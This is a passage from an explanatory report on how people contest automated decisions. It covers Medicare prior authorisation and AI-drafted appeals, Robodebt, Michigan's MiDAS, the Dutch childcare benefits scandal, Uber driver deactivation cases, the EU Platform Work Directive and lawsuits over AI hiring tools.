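California's data are even less useful. The latest comparable figures KFF found for the state's marketplace show a 21% denial rate in 2023, more than a year before SB 1120 took effect. The Trump administration opposes state laws on AI, so insurers may face fewer of them in future.

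### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare seldom requires prior authorisation, but on January 1, 2026 CMS began testing it for more treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, electrical nerve stimulators and some orthopaedic pain treatments. Technology companies review the requests with AI and other tools, and a clinician must confirm any refusal.

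CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse too many requests. A doctor can resubmit a refused request, or provide the treatment and appeal if Medicare then refuses to pay. The second option is risky for expensive treatments, because the patient or doctor may have to cover the cost if the appeal fails.

An earlier Medicare prior authorisation programme for non-emergency ambulance rides saved about $650 million over four years, but savings alone don't show whether the refusals were right. To check this for WISeR, CMS could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, as HHS OIG did for Medicare Advantage. In March 2026, KFF said that public information about the technology was limited.

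### Appeals drafted with language models

Patients can now ask a chatbot to write their appeal, and several companies and non-profits offer specialised tools. A model can draft an argument from a denial letter and medical records within minutes. This should help most when the evidence already exists, as in HHS OIG's cases where the insurer's own file proved the medical need. A letter pointing out that Medicare has no five-year limit on walkers might have been enough for the patient with the cane. But a model cannot supply a missing test result, and it may invent a medical study, which would damage an otherwise good appeal.

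The success rates that companies advertise are weak evidence of how much their tools help. One company, Claimable, says more than 80% of its appeals succeed, but Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 80.7% of appealed denials in 2024, and a company can choose cases it expects to win. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of people whose insurers had denied them care, and compare how many in each half got the treatment. It would also capture what may be the main benefit, that more people appeal.

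More appeals would be costly for insurers. If patients had appealed all 3.6 million unchallenged Medicare Advantage denials from 2024, and each appeal had taken a doctor half an hour to review, insurers would have needed about 1,000 more full-time doctors. They could reduce that work by denying fewer valid requests or by using software to sort and summarise appeals. KFF notes that the public knows little about insurers' automated systems, so it is hard to know how much insurers already use software for this.

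Insurers have publicly responded mostly by addressing prior authorisation itself. In June 2025 many of the largest insurers promised to require it for fewer treatments, explain their decisions better and approve more requests immediately by 2027. KFF has found little detail about what they have changed since.

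## Appeals against benefit and tax decisions

A benefits agency that wrongly decides it has overpaid someone can take money from her, whereas a health insurer that wrongly denies a claim withholds its own. The agency often does this by reducing her later benefits or seizing a tax refund, and it may not need a court's permission first. If she misses the appeal deadline, she may have to repay money she has already spent on rent.

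Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are the best documented cases of appeals failing under these conditions. They are well known because they ended in inquiries, lawsuits and refunds. An agency that corrects its mistakes after the first few appeals is unlikely to face a public inquiry, so these cases are not a basis for estimating how often appeals against benefit decisions fail.

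### How Robodebt created false debts

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income people reported while on benefits with their tax office records. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods. The department's software spread the tax figure evenly over the period and treated the result as fortnightly income.

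Suppose a woman works for half the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the 13 fortnights with a job | A$2,000 each | A$1,000 each |
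| Income in the 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 each | A$1,000 each |
| Correct benefit per fortnight without a job | A$550 | A$100 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

She reported her income correctly, and the tax office has the right total of A$26,000. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. That assumption does little harm to someone with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

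When the software found a difference, the department asked the person to explain it. If they did not send enough information, the department decided that they owed money. The government then deducted the debt from later benefits, intercepted tax refunds or took money from bank accounts, as the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Some people could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

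The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures do not give an error rate, because some of the people had been overpaid. When the department recalculated debts from better information, some were at least as large as the amount it had already collected. Even so, averaging alone gave it no legal basis for demanding money.

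### Why losing at the tribunal did not stop Robodebt

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) often had a strong case. The minister Bill Shorten told parliament that from 2016 the tribunal made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Terry Carney, a tribunal member for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts were unenforceable. He also held that recipients did not have to disprove them with payslips (The New Daily, 2023).

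Carney said the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. But it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt had no legal basis. An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier, where the decision would have become public. First-tier decisions on benefits were generally unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases.

The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission into the scheme found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in these decisions and continued averaging. Not appealing also protected the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, from bad publicity. A public defeat would have put all A$1.763 billion of the scheme's debts in doubt, while accepting a defeat without appealing cost the government one debt, on average about A$4,100.

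Knowledge of the rulings also spread poorly inside the department. The manager of its appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key ruling from 2017. According to The New Daily (2023), she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person. The staff had other work, but someone could at least have kept a list of the cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging.

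Better record-keeping might not have been enough, because the government had received warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

A person could also win an appeal without raising the legal question. If the woman in the example found her old payslips, the department could recalculate her debt as zero. She would then have no reason to continue her appeal, and the department would keep sending the same letter to other people.

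Two test cases in the Federal Court put more pressure on the government. The government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt before the court could rule on averaging. But in November 2019 it conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid, and the court made a declaration to that effect. The scheme ended that month, and lawyers filed a class action for everyone affected.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends publishing first-tier decisions that matter for law or policy and telling senior officials about them. It also recommends that the agency not start or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows this. The pause in collection would help individuals most directly.

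### Michigan's automated fraud findings

MiDAS, a $47 million system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013. It also reviewed claims from the previous six years, so some people had to defend claims from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

Claimants in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* described a process in which MiDAS sent a person a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. The questionnaire asked whether she had intentionally given false information but did not explain the basis for the suspicion. She had ten days to answer. The agency often put the questionnaire in her online benefits account, which she might have stopped checking after finding a job. If she did not reply, the system could find her guilty of fraud.

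Fraud requires intent, which comparing wage records cannot establish. The agency in effect treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone who had received $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest.

Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. The results come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except for the total number of reversals, which the Small Business Association of Michigan reports.

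| Who made the finding | Unappealed cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 cases) |

This is unusually good evidence, because agencies seldom check decisions that nobody appealed. Appeals had resolved only another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Even if every one of those appeals had succeeded, appeals alone would have left almost nine times as many wrong fraud findings in place.

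The often repeated error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, smaller review, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The 85% rate is a better measure of decisions made by the computer alone because it covers all the unappealed cases.

Neither percentage shows how many people had received the right amount of benefits. In most reversals, the agency still thought it had overpaid the person but accepted that she had not committed fraud. Partway through the review, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), partly because it had often not collected the penalty. In other cases, the agency had also been wrong about the overpayment. Employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks she claimed benefits.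 This resembles the mistake in Robodebt.

Human involvement does not appear to be a sufficient safeguard, because the investigators still wrongly accused people of fraud in more than four cases out of ten. The state reversed a smaller share of their findings than of the computer's, but the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them, so the gap does not measure how much they improved decisions.

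### The Michigan lawsuits

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. It committed to this and other reforms when it settled a federal lawsuit, as its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) explains. The larger review followed pressure from Sander Levin, the member of Congress who had requested the first inquiry, according to the Associated Press (2017).

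Getting compensation took longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a Michigan appeals court held that the plaintiffs had sued too late, counting the filing period from the agency's notices. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the period began only when the agency took their money. The later start date mattered for people who had never seen a notice and learned of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund.

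The same court decided in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. A few months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* sued individual officials and the companies that worked on the software. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity from the due process claim at that early stage. It relied on the right to notice and a hearing recognized in cases such as *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it let the claim proceed without deciding who was responsible for the system.

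### The Dutch risk model and the recovery rule

Parents in the Dutch scandal suffered from both a model that helped choose whom to check and a separate, strict rule about how much they had to repay, though accounts often blame an algorithm.

The Dutch tax authority's model gave applications for childcare benefits a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

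Officials created a debt by applying the recovery rule, not by giving a parent a high score. The rule also covered parents they had selected in other ways, such as through investigations of childcare agencies. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to prove afterwards that they had paid the full cost of childcare, including their own contribution. If they could prove only part of it, the tax authority could cancel their benefit for the entire year and demand all of it back.

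One family received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174.30 of it. Under the "all-or-nothing" rule, they owed the full amount, more than seven times the sum in question. In another case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros.

The model would have selected different parents if it had not used nationality as an input, but the rule would have treated them just as harshly. A proportionate rule would have greatly reduced what parents owed without ending the discrimination. On appeal, the court examined a parent's receipts and contracts but not the authority's reasons for selecting her, so she could dispute every document without learning those reasons.

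### Why Dutch courts upheld the rule for years

Australian tribunal members rejected averaging, but the department ignored them. In the Netherlands, the tax authority won because the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019. The division explains why in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own conduct that ends with an apology.

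The court received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefits between 2008 and 2020 and decided 1,591 of them. About 1,000 involved parents whose benefit the authority had reduced to zero. In the earliest of these cases, the parents could often prove almost none of their costs. One family could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. The law did not say what should happen if a parent proved only part of the cost, and the court accepted the authority's strict interpretation.

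That interpretation became a problem as the typical mistake got smaller, because the judges thought it left them no room to apply the principle of proportionality, under which the consequences of a decision must not be excessive for its purpose. They also noted that lawmakers had deliberately left out a hardship clause. The government had rejected advice to include one, and parliament had voted down amendments.

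Judges discussed the problem intensively in 2014 and 2016 but kept the rule. Some staff later said they found it hard to object to unjust results because the court put so much weight on consistency. Parliament's demands for tougher action against benefit fraud also mattered.

The Rotterdam District Court was already taking an alternative approach, allowing parents to keep a proportionate share, and wrote to the Council of State to explain its reasoning. The Council's judges discussed the letter in 2014 but never answered it.

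The administrative judges also had misleading information about the consequences of upholding a debt. When they asked how parents would cope, the tax authority's representatives said that parents who had not acted with intent or gross negligence could get a payment plan, and that after 24 affordable instalments the authority would not collect the rest. In practice, the authority ignored some of the parents' other debts when it calculated what they could afford. Disputes about collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges saw little of what happened after their rulings.

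From 2015 the court also helped parents reach settlements in about 100 cases. The parents got a better result, but the court now thinks the settlements distracted it from changing the rule. Nobody recorded the settlements, and the lower courts did not know about them. Like the Australian department's unpublished defeats, they resolved individual cases but left the old rule in place for everyone else.

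Some appeals succeeded. In March 2017 the court ruled that the tax authority had acted unlawfully by abruptly stopping payments in one of its fraud investigations. The national ombudsman counted 232 affected families, only a few of whom had taken their cases to the highest court. After the ruling, an official at the authority wrote a highly critical memo, but the authority did not act on it.

On October 23, 2019, the court reinterpreted the law and required the authority to act proportionately. It also expressly gave parents who had lost under the old rule a way to benefit. Parliament later added the hardship clause. Most legal scholars who have since commented think the old interpretation was wrong, though the court points out that they had not criticised it before October 2019.

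### Compensation in 2026

Most people affected by Robodebt in Australia got their refunds in late 2020, and in 2022 the government paid a further A$112 million under the first class action settlement. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, the 2022 payments were roughly the interest people could have earned on the money the government had taken.

The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

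People the government wrongly collected money from can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had repaid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury and also covers financial losses. The settlement includes some close relatives who became mentally ill after a death that a robodebt had contributed to.

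According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, the administrator expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Individual payments would start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. People had to register by May 2026 to get anything from the new settlement, although the government held the records that showed whose debts it had calculated by averaging.

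The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after its review, separate from the *Bauserman* settlement. The review had a clear advantage over the Australian registration process because the agency looked for wrong decisions itself, without people having to ask.

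The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and had recognised roughly 40,000 by early 2025. A flat payment spares parents from proving small losses, but it is generous to someone who repaid €2,000 and doesn't cover the loss of a home. Parents with larger losses have to seek more compensation, which has taken years. When the government proposed extending the scheme to more groups, the Raad van State warned of further imbalances and questioned whether more delay was avoidable.

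### Australia's planned framework

Appeals against decisions made by people, not just software, can succeed at high rates. In the UK, people assess claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and in recent years tribunals have decided about two-thirds of hearings over it in the claimant's favour. The tribunal helps the claimants who reach it, but a success rate that stays so high for years suggests that the department learns little from the appeals it loses.

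Australia's Royal Commission wanted general rules for automated decisions as well as better use of tribunal rulings. It recommended a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms used in the systems. It also suggested a body to audit the systems. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

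More than three years after the commission reported, the general law still does not exist. The Attorney-General's Department set out options in a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, and consulted during 2024 and early 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities in July 2026.

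A smaller change has been in how officials prepare legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) says that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. This should force officials to raise the legal question that the Robodebt proposal avoided, but parliament can still authorise automation without giving people a useful appeal.

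According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), an algorithm made the final decision on aged care funding for older Australians for most of a year, and staff could not override it. In Idaho, by contrast, employees could at least raise the disability budgets they reviewed. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) said that even the tribunal in Australia could only order a new automated assessment, after which the system would decide again. After pressure from the Senate, the Australian government allowed staff to correct results, but only those that are "clearly incorrect".

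Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones and offer a fast review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still working on its own version, according to a press report that Chaney republished (Kate Chaney MP, 2026). Santow and Sacher (2026), researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, have criticised a disability support bill for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards.

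### French duties to explain

France already has general rules of this kind. Under a 2016 law, an authority that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must say so in the decision. On request, it must explain in understandable terms how far the algorithm contributed, which data were used and where they came from, and which parameters were applied to that person, with their weights where appropriate. Canada's directive also requires explanations, but the French duty is statutory and applies well beyond central government.

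Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks this notice. An authority also may not decide an internal appeal solely by algorithm. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an authority must understand its algorithm well enough to explain it in detail, and therefore may not rely solely on a program that can revise its own rules without the authority's control.

Such rules would have helped the woman in the Robodebt example. The letter would have told her that an algorithm had produced the debt, and she could have seen from the explanation that dividing A$26,000 by 26 ignored her months without work. Someone else with the same debt would still have had to make their own request, since an individual explanation does not oblige an authority to reopen other cases.

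The French rules may also be hard to apply to the Dutch risk model. An authority could claim that it doesn't have to explain a score that only selects people for a check, because the score is arguably not the basis of the later decision. France's family benefits fund uses such a score. In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the score before the country's highest administrative court, arguing that it discriminates against poorer and more vulnerable households. Because they challenged the scoring system itself, they did not have to wait for one of those households to be told it owed money, appeal and discover that a score had led to the check.

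## Challenges by workers and job applicants

A driver who works through an app can lose her income when the app locks her out, but she at least knows when this happened and which company did it. A job applicant usually gets only a rejection and may never learn that software ranked her. This is probably one reason the best documented challenges by workers and applicants come from drivers.

### Three drivers who won and one who lost

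Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, because it suspected them of fraud. It told all four that the decision was final and gave only one of them any details. With the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), the drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They argued that the decisions were solely automated and breached Article 22 of the GDPR.

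Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud and that two employees from its risk team had to agree before it closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. Internal protocols also required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's output (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). The district court found that none of the decisions were fully automated, so it denied the drivers an explanation of the algorithm. EU Law Analysis (2021) criticises parts of the reasoning but welcomes a parallel ruling against Ola, another ride-hailing company.

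On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in favour of three of the four drivers. Uber had failed to show how its employees influenced the decisions, so the court did not need to find that they had done nothing. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based risk team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to deactivate the account permanently. The court concluded that the review was little more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

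The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this, so the court thought it plausible that a human had really intervened. The driver therefore had no right under the GDPR to learn how the software had assessed them.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The court decided two related cases on the same day, one about other Uber drivers and one about Ola. It treated several everyday decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores, as automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*.

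Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind these decisions and their respective weights "at an aggregated level" (translated from the Dutch). The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons. Suppose a fraud score depends mainly on detours and cancelled trips. A driver could learn from aggregate weights that detours mattered most, but not which of her trips the software had mistaken for detours. She needs the data about her own trips to identify those mistakes and point out, for example, that a road was closed. The court also ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind the decisions, in a way that let them check its accuracy.

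Drivers can demand some of their data in "machine-readable form", and the court in the Ola case held that PDF files do not qualify, WageIndicator reports. The format matters because a union that wants to compare hundreds of drivers can do little with PDFs.

Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything, because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information. But it applied the right only to solely automated decisions, so the fourth driver could not use it. Metikoš considers this too narrow, since an algorithm can be crucial even if a human makes the final decision. He notes that the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

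The drivers won their case but did not get their explanation promptly. On October 5, 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied for two of them and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, which corresponds to 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day. Uber had sent more information about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors used, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU is a union that supported the claimants, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency, gives the same figures. Eurofound's record ends with this ruling, so it is unclear whether the two drivers ever received a proper answer.

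### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. It concluded that Uber had, without any human involvement, temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low ratings. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights organisation filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch authority on the case.

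Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, though even a brief suspension costs a driver income. It called the fine disproportionate and announced an appeal, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also said that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That figure covers one reason for deactivation in one year, while the fine covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and includes the temporary suspensions.

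The fine does not compensate the drivers, so a Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action to seek compensation. In another collective action, listed in the Dutch court register as *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when it sets pay and assigns rides automatically. If that action succeeds, drivers could contest the many small decisions that determine their earnings as well as decisions to end their work.

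### A faster procedure for platform workers

The Uber drivers needed years and a union's support to establish that they had any rights they could use. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), adopted in October 2024, is meant to make that process much shorter for people in their position. It covers decisions that software takes or merely supports, so the fourth driver would not have lost because an interview had taken place. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, puts the number of people who work through such platforms in the EU at more than 28 million.

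| Step | What the directive requires when a platform closes an account | What the three successful Uber drivers got |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A written statement, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect | A message about fraud without details |
| Contact | A person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons | No evidence that anyone had contacted them |
| Review | A precise written reply within two weeks of the request | A statement that the decision was final |
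| Correction | Rectification or, if that is impossible, adequate compensation | A court order for information, and penalty payments for two of them |

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise disadvantage them for doing so. These protections could help reviewers overcome the kind of loyalty that kept some recruiters and bankers from questioning their employers' guidelines. But a reviewer who loses her bonus for siding with drivers too often will find it hard to prove that this was the reason.

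If a decision violated a worker's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the software or no longer using it. Few of the other rules on individual challenges require such steps.

The procedure still has gaps. The platform reviews its own decision, and the directive does not require it to keep the account open in the meantime. A driver who earns €600 a week would lose €1,200 during a two-week wait, even though the reply arrived on time. The article on review also excludes people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, which has its own complaint rules. Platforms might argue that some of their self-employed workers belong to this group.

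Privacy International, a campaign group, wants notices to contain more than the directive clearly requires. It wants platforms to give the job titles of the people involved and say how long each took to review the decision. These details might have settled the argument about human involvement in the Uber case without a trial. If an app locks a driver out because her photo does not match the one on file, the group also wants the platform to tell her which photo the software used, how close the match was and how close it had to be. She could then see, for example, that she had narrowly failed because her hair was different in the old photo.

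### Progress on national laws

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell, lawyers at a firm that represents employers, wrote that it was uncertain how member states would do so. Ireland had begun work on legislation, according to Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap for Employer Compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive*, and Germany was still debating its approach. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps. All of these accounts predate the deadline, so they do not show which countries met it.

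A directive generally does not bind a private company until national law implements it, so a driver in a country that is late in implementing the directive cannot rely on it alone to demand a reply from Uber within two weeks. She can still rely on the GDPR if the decision was solely automated, and she may have rights under existing employment law.

### What the deactivation figures leave out

Data on appeals against deactivation are much worse than data on content moderation or health insurance. Most figures count deactivations rather than appeals, and come from organisations that have a stake in the result.

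New York City investigated Uber Eats and found that it had automatically deactivated delivery workers over cancelled orders, even when the cancellation was not their fault. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Delivery migrant workers incl. from Bangladesh, Türkiye allegedly subjected to deactivations* puts the number of workers reportedly affected at more than 10,000 in about ten months. In California, the civil rights group Asian Law Caucus and the drivers' organisation Rideshare Drivers United surveyed 810 drivers for a report published in 2023. About two-thirds said that Uber or Lyft had deactivated them at least temporarily.

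| Source | Figure | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021 | Wants to show that the fine was disproportionate |
| New York City | Reportedly over 10,000 unfair deactivations at Uber Eats, December 2023 to September 2024 | Was enforcing its own rules against the company |
| Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United | About two-thirds of 810 surveyed drivers in California deactivated at some point | Campaign for stronger protection |

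The survey probably overstates how common deactivation is, because drivers who have lost an account have more reason to answer. Uber's figure is narrow because it excludes fraud, which was the accusation in the Amsterdam case. None of the three sources gives the number of workers who appealed or who got their accounts back. To calculate appeal and overturn rates, a regulator would need each platform to report appeals, reinstatements, and separate counts of temporary and permanent deactivations.

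The New York case also shows that workers can get their accounts back without winning an appeal. Hamilton reported in *Uber Eats Ordered to Pay $3.5M Over NYC Delivery Worker Pay* that Uber agreed in January 2026 to reinstate workers and to pay $3.15 million to 48,000 workers. The money, about $66 per worker, was for unpaid time on cancelled trips and would not make up for months without work.

Seattle has a more general law, which requires large delivery apps to set clear deactivation policies and explain them to workers. Uber and Instacart sued to block it in 2024, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in March 2026, according to the Seattle City Attorney's Office (*App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, 2026). The ruling keeps the law in force but is not evidence of how many workers have used it successfully.

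### Is a candidate score a consumer report?

Employers also use software to rank job applicants before anyone reads their applications. On January 20, 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a supplier of this software, in a California state court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) relies on the federal law that lets people dispute errors in their credit reports.

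The applicants allege that Eightfold secretly compiled files on them and rated their likelihood of success from 0 to 5, as Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* explains. It also allegedly labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In an interview quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026), Kistler complained that she got no feedback, "so I can't address the issue".

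The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more than credit. A consumer report can be any information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency supplies to help an employer decide whether to hire them. If Eightfold's scores qualify, an applicant would gain several rights:

1. The employer must tell her that it will obtain a report and get her written permission.
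2. If it intends to reject her because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights.
3. She can dispute wrong or incomplete information with Eightfold, which must investigate.

The second right would be the most valuable, because she would learn about a mistake before the employer made its final decision. She might otherwise see the data but not the score, since the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the file that an agency must show people on request.

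Eightfold's main defence is that it is a software company, not a consumer reporting agency. It says employers use its software internally to analyse information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The complaint alleges that Eightfold also collects data from social media and other online sources, as Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports. The dispute may therefore depend largely on where the data came from, because a program that only sorts the résumés an employer has received looks much less like a credit bureau than one that adds outside information about the applicants.

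The CFPB supported a reading close to the applicants' in a 2024 circular on background files and hiring scores, but withdrew the circular along with its other guidance in May 2025. By late April 2026 the case had moved to federal court, and Eightfold had asked the judge to dismiss it. The applicants' theory will remain untested unless the court rejects the request and then decides whether the Act applies.

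Even if the applicants win, the Act would help more with some errors than others. Someone whose file lists the wrong employer can send a contract or a payslip. She would probably find it harder to disprove that she is an introvert, or that her chance of success is 2 out of 5. She could argue that Eightfold must delete a label it cannot verify, but a court might regard the label as an opinion drawn from accurate facts.

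### Who holds the evidence about a hiring tool

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, another supplier of hiring software, alleging that its tools had discriminated against applicants. The lawsuit shows how hard it can be to find evidence when one company supplies the software and many others use it.

Mobley's side first needed to know which employers used the tools. In July 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its HiredScore AI features, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025). Workday had objected that it introduced HiredScore only after the lawsuit began. The list was to go to an outside administrator, HR Dive reported, so an applicant could not learn from the list alone which employer's software had ranked her.

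On May 29, 2026, however, the court refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the court found the data were protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results in their work. This could encourage companies to run such tests through their lawyers, who could then keep unfavourable results confidential.

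The court also ruled that Workday could not be forced to produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own the data under their contracts with Workday (CDF Labor Law (2026)). The plaintiffs may still be able to get the data from the employers, but they would have to ask many of them separately. Showing a disparity without the data would be hard. If a tool passes 13% of younger applicants and 10% of equally qualified older ones, the plaintiffs would need about 1,800 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many individual employers will not have that many for comparable jobs.

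European applicants can face a similar obstacle. In Galina Meister's case in 2012, the EU Court of Justice held that equality law does not entitle a rejected applicant to know whether the employer hired somebody else. But if the employer refuses to disclose any information, a court may count this as one sign of discrimination.

### After the job has gone

A platform can usually restore a driver's account without taking anyone else's away, but an employer with one vacancy cannot give a rejected applicant the job without displacing the person who has already started it. American courts can order an employer to hire someone it discriminated against, but they are reluctant to remove the person already in the post. German equality law generally gives a rejected applicant only a claim to money.

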